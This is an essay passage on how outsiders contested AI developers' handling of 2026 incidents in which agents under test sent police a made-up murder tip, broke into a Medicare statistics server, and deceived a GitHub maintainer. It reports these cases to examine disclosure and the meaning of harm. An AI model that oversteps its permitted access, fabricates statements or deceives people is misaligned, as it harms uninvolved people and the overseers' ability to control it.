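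People who can't judge the audit can still ask the auditor what she asked to see and didn't get, who wrote her instructions, and whether the company could have stopped her from publishing. They can also ask to comment on the instructions before she starts, when adding a harm for her to examine takes much less work than it would after she has signed the report. A company could help by publishing the part of the contract that sets out what the auditor will examine, and it could do so without revealing anything about how its models work.

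## Cases in which outsiders contested an AI developer's boundaries

People can comment on a test before it starts only if they know about it. In 2026 several organisations learned that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser) had already affected them during a test or training run they had never heard of. Some then disputed how the developer had handled or described the incident. The disputes were about what counts as harm and how soon a developer should tell the people its models have affected.

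### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website didn't give one.

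Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out sending forms. This list is a boundary judgment in Ulrich's wide sense, because it sets out how a model browsing the web might harm somebody. The gap was probably an oversight, since anyone who had thought of false murder tips is unlikely to have decided that they didn't matter.

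The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the website's records, where it had gone to spam, so no detective had wasted time on it. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact".

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though they didn't say that the impact was any larger. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". They had found no sign of a break-in, but said it was no less serious that an AI system had made up a tip and presented it as coming from someone who knew about a murder.

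"Minimal" mixes fact and value, like "insignificant" in the engineer's report on silt. The police wanted Anthropic to count the false statement, whatever its effect, and the weeks in which they hadn't known about it. They didn't dispute how small the effect was. They didn't need to know anything about language models to make this objection, but they did need Anthropic to tell them about the tip.

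Anthropic said it had informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review. It added that Claude seemed to have been producing example content and not "trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". That distinction matters to researchers who want to know what a model is trying to do, but it would have mattered much less to a detective who had spent a day on the tip, because he would have lost the day whatever Claude's aim was.

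Anthropic's report also announced that the company had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was sure its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It had also built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests. The police may have complained shortly before this announcement, since CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) covered the case while Anthropic was still planning to publish. But the complaint probably didn't prompt the tools, because a company is unlikely to build and test them in a day or two, and Anthropic had known about the tip since 28 September.

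Anthropic had also strengthened its monitoring before the police complained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that steps in when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic had given Haiku internet access, so such a filter might well have let the tip through.

### An email to the public inbox

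On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a search of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

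In the email, which was about a "security vulnerability", OpenAI said that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and that the company had no evidence the model had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. Although OpenAI disclosed its model's role, it reported the incident much as an outside researcher would report a flaw in someone else's server, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after it was sent. OpenAI's decision to report the incident as a security vulnerability therefore helped determine who found out and when.

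Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. In November, he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but also "minor in terms of direct implications" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

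Anyone who knows the dates can complain about the delay, but checking OpenAI's statement about patients' records takes technical expertise. Even with specialists helping, Services Australia's security staff could not confirm until 15 September that the vulnerability existed. Albanese had to rely on people like these for the facts, but he could judge for himself whether twelve weeks was too long.

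The delay has two parts, though, and they raise different questions:

| | Philadelphia | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer noticed | 72 days | Up to 54 days |
| From then until it told the organisation affected | 9 days | At least 29 days |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

How quickly a company could have found one false tip, or one break-in among billions of runs, is largely a technical question. A lay person can ask it but will struggle to judge the answer. Once the company has noticed, the timing depends much more on how it weighs its own wish to be certain against the other side's interest in knowing. OpenAI might say that it needed a month to confirm what had happened, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether this was true. She could still ask why it hadn't sent a provisional warning in August. The totals are almost the same, but this question is more awkward for OpenAI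 than for Anthropic, which took nine days. (Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, which would make it ten.)

In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. The company wrote, "We are sorry," and did not defend its timing. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in early October and set out new internal measures.

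The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were good but not designed to recognise something this new. OpenAI would have been entitled to ask Prime Minister Albanese why the news took nine days to get from one part of his government to another. He would have owed an answer too, although the government's delay wouldn't have excused the 83 days before it.

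### A stranger in the test

In the third case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The people affected included the maintainer of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub, whom the model deceived. Liu and Gold, reporting for CNN, quote the institute as saying it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so severely without prompting.

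The exercise was about a simulated network, but the institute had left a way out of the simulation, and real people were outside it. The maintainer was affected without being involved. In Ulrich's terms, the question is who acted as his witness when the institute designed the test.

He couldn't have done it himself, because neither he nor the institute knew the model would choose him. This is a version of the difficulty Goodin found in the all-affected principle. Whom a test affects depends on what the model does, and once it has internet access, it might affect almost anybody online, so the institute couldn't have consulted them all. But one person at the planning meeting could have spoken for them by asking what the model could do to somebody who wasn't part of the test.

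Asking that question requires no knowledge of hacking. Answering it fully would require a great deal, but the institute could have protected strangers without a full answer by not giving the model internet access. It presumably had a reason for giving access, perhaps that real attackers look things up online and a model tested offline might seem less dangerous than it is. Someone would then have had to decide whether a more realistic result was worth the risk to people who hadn't agreed to take part. Computer security specialists can estimate that risk, but they have no special authority to accept it on a stranger's behalf.

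GitHub's terms of service came closest to representing the maintainer's interests before the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed the models had violated the terms. Afterwards, the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. The terms could have helped the maintainer beforehand only if someone had planned the test with them in mind.

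The institute published its findings on 4 August, so the public learned about the case from the organisation that had made the mistake. An OpenAI model took 2 of the 19 unauthorised actions the institute listed. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Anthropic replied that there was no evidence of "an escape from a secure environment", and OpenAI replied that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Both points help people who want to know how well the models' containment works or how the public versions behave, but it makes no difference to the maintainer whether the model broke out of a secure environment or someone had left the environment unsecured.

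### Whether "no harm" means that nothing serious happened

Each case came with a similar reassurance. Anthropic reported minimal impact, OpenAI had no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and the UK institute had no evidence of real-world harm. All three statements cover only the consequences up to that point, and only as far as anyone had looked.

The institute's statement is the most interesting, because Anthropic wrote in its account of the same test that the model's actions "impacted real people". Both can be true only if deceiving someone doesn't in itself count as harming him. Many people would accept that if the deception took only an hour of his time. Others would say he has a right not to be an unwitting subject in a government's test, and security researchers can't settle that disagreement by examining the logs.

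Albanese said that a similar incident elsewhere might have worse effects. His reasoning counts what could easily have happened as well as what did. In much the same way, few people would say that a driver who runs a red light at three in the morning has done nothing serious, even if he hits nobody and the impact is minimal. How easily something worse could have happened is a factual question, and the outsiders may be the experts on it. The police know how often a false tip gets past the spam filter and what a detective does with it, which Anthropic probably doesn't know.

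The developers' narrower measure has some merit. If every unauthorised action counted as grave, readers couldn't tell a tip in a spam folder from the theft of a million medical records. Anthropic ranked its October cases below the hacking incidents it had reported earlier "from an alignment and security perspective". By stating that perspective, it declared its boundary, as Ulrich asks. The police's complaint is compatible with this ranking. They objected to inferring from "minimal impact" that there was "little to complain about", which Anthropic hadn't done but a hurried reader might.

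### What changed and why

The dates and surrounding events support crediting a change to the people who complained before it in only some of the cases.

| Change | When | Did an outsider's complaint cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI apologised to Australia | 28 September | Probably, since Albanese had complained publicly a few days earlier |
| OpenAI described new safeguards to members of parliament | Early October | Partly, though it had begun searching its records for incidents before anyone in Australia knew of one |
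| Anthropic announced that it had cut off live internet access in internal evaluations | 9 October | Probably not, for the reasons given above |
| The UK institute stopped enabling internet access as standard in cyber tests | By 23 October | Probably not, since the institute had observed and reported the problem itself |
| Australia announced plans for an AI regulator with power to impose penalties | 10 November | Partly, though the complaint was the government's own |

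Australia's plans aren't law yet, and they may end up weaker than the announcement suggests. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that AI laws due from 2027 might require companies to report breaches. In November ministers went further and said the regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. But the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time.

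The wording of such a rule will be another boundary judgment. The Philadelphia tip wouldn't clearly have been a cybersecurity incident, because the model used a public form in the ordinary way and didn't break into anything. The review's recommendation is wider and includes "misaligned behaviour". Even under that wording, a company could argue, as Anthropic did about Haiku, that the model was only doing its task. And a duty to notify the government wouldn't require the company to notify the maintainer of a software project.

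The White House demanded something close to what the Philadelphia police wanted. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the White House AI task force told companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and called this "not optional". However, nothing suggests that the police had much influence on this demand. Anthropic itself had briefed the White House on the incidents, and Cross links the demand to a different one, in which agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

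### What an ordinary citizen could have achieved

If the murder victim's sister had wanted to make the same argument as the police, she would first have had to hear about the tip. Anthropic left the organisations in its report unnamed, partly because they had asked it to, so she would have depended on the police to make the connection public. She could then have written to Anthropic that a false lead in her brother's case was not a minimal matter to her. Her objection would have been at least as good as the police's, and she would have known better how such news affects a family. Anthropic might have sent her a thoughtful reply, but she could hardly have made it do more. She probably couldn't have sued under the California law that the nonprofits are using, because she had lost no money or property because of the tip.

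OpenAI's email arrived by the route the public would use, and nobody looked at it for a day and a half, even though the sender was one of the best-known companies in the world and was reporting an actual break-in. A pensioner who had written to the same address to ask whether an AI agent could get into Medicare's computers would have had no evidence to offer, and it is hard to believe that her question would have reached the prime minister at all.

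Albanese could speak directly to Altman, address the United Nations, order a review and promise legislation. Yet his government's review doesn't rely on good arguments alone. It recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage" with them. The Philadelphia police also had official status, as well as readers' sympathy, but it is difficult to identify anything Anthropic did because of their complaint.

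A citizen's best hope may be someone who can obtain documents. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. They show in detail how slowly the news travelled on both sides. A voter couldn't have demanded these papers herself, but she could have suggested that a senator request them. She wouldn't have needed to know anything about computers to want to see who knew what, and when.

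### Whether anyone argued polemically

None of these objections is polemical in Ulrich's strict sense, which would mean putting forward another boundary only to show that the developer's was open to question. The police and the prime minister said what was unacceptable and expected the developer to comply. Albanese came closest to a polemical objection when he granted that the direct implications were minor but denied that this settled how serious the incident was. This objection removes the support for one conclusion without disputing any fact. But he then used the point to argue for new laws, so he has to defend boundary judgments of his own, such as which incidents companies must report and to whom.

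Ulrich meant the polemical objection for an opponent who won't admit to having drawn a boundary. The developers didn't fully fit that description either. Anthropic limited its claim to the cases it had identified "to date" and said its view of them might change, and OpenAI conceded the main point within days of Albanese's complaint.

People with authority also need this way of arguing less than someone like the maintainer, who can't compel an answer. He could have asked the institute, "If deceiving me wasn't harm, what would have been?" The question wouldn't commit him to any definition of harm. The institute could limit its claim by replying that it had meant stolen data or damaged software, or it could admit that it should have counted him. He would need no technical training to ask, but somebody would first have to tell him that a machine, not a person, had written to him.
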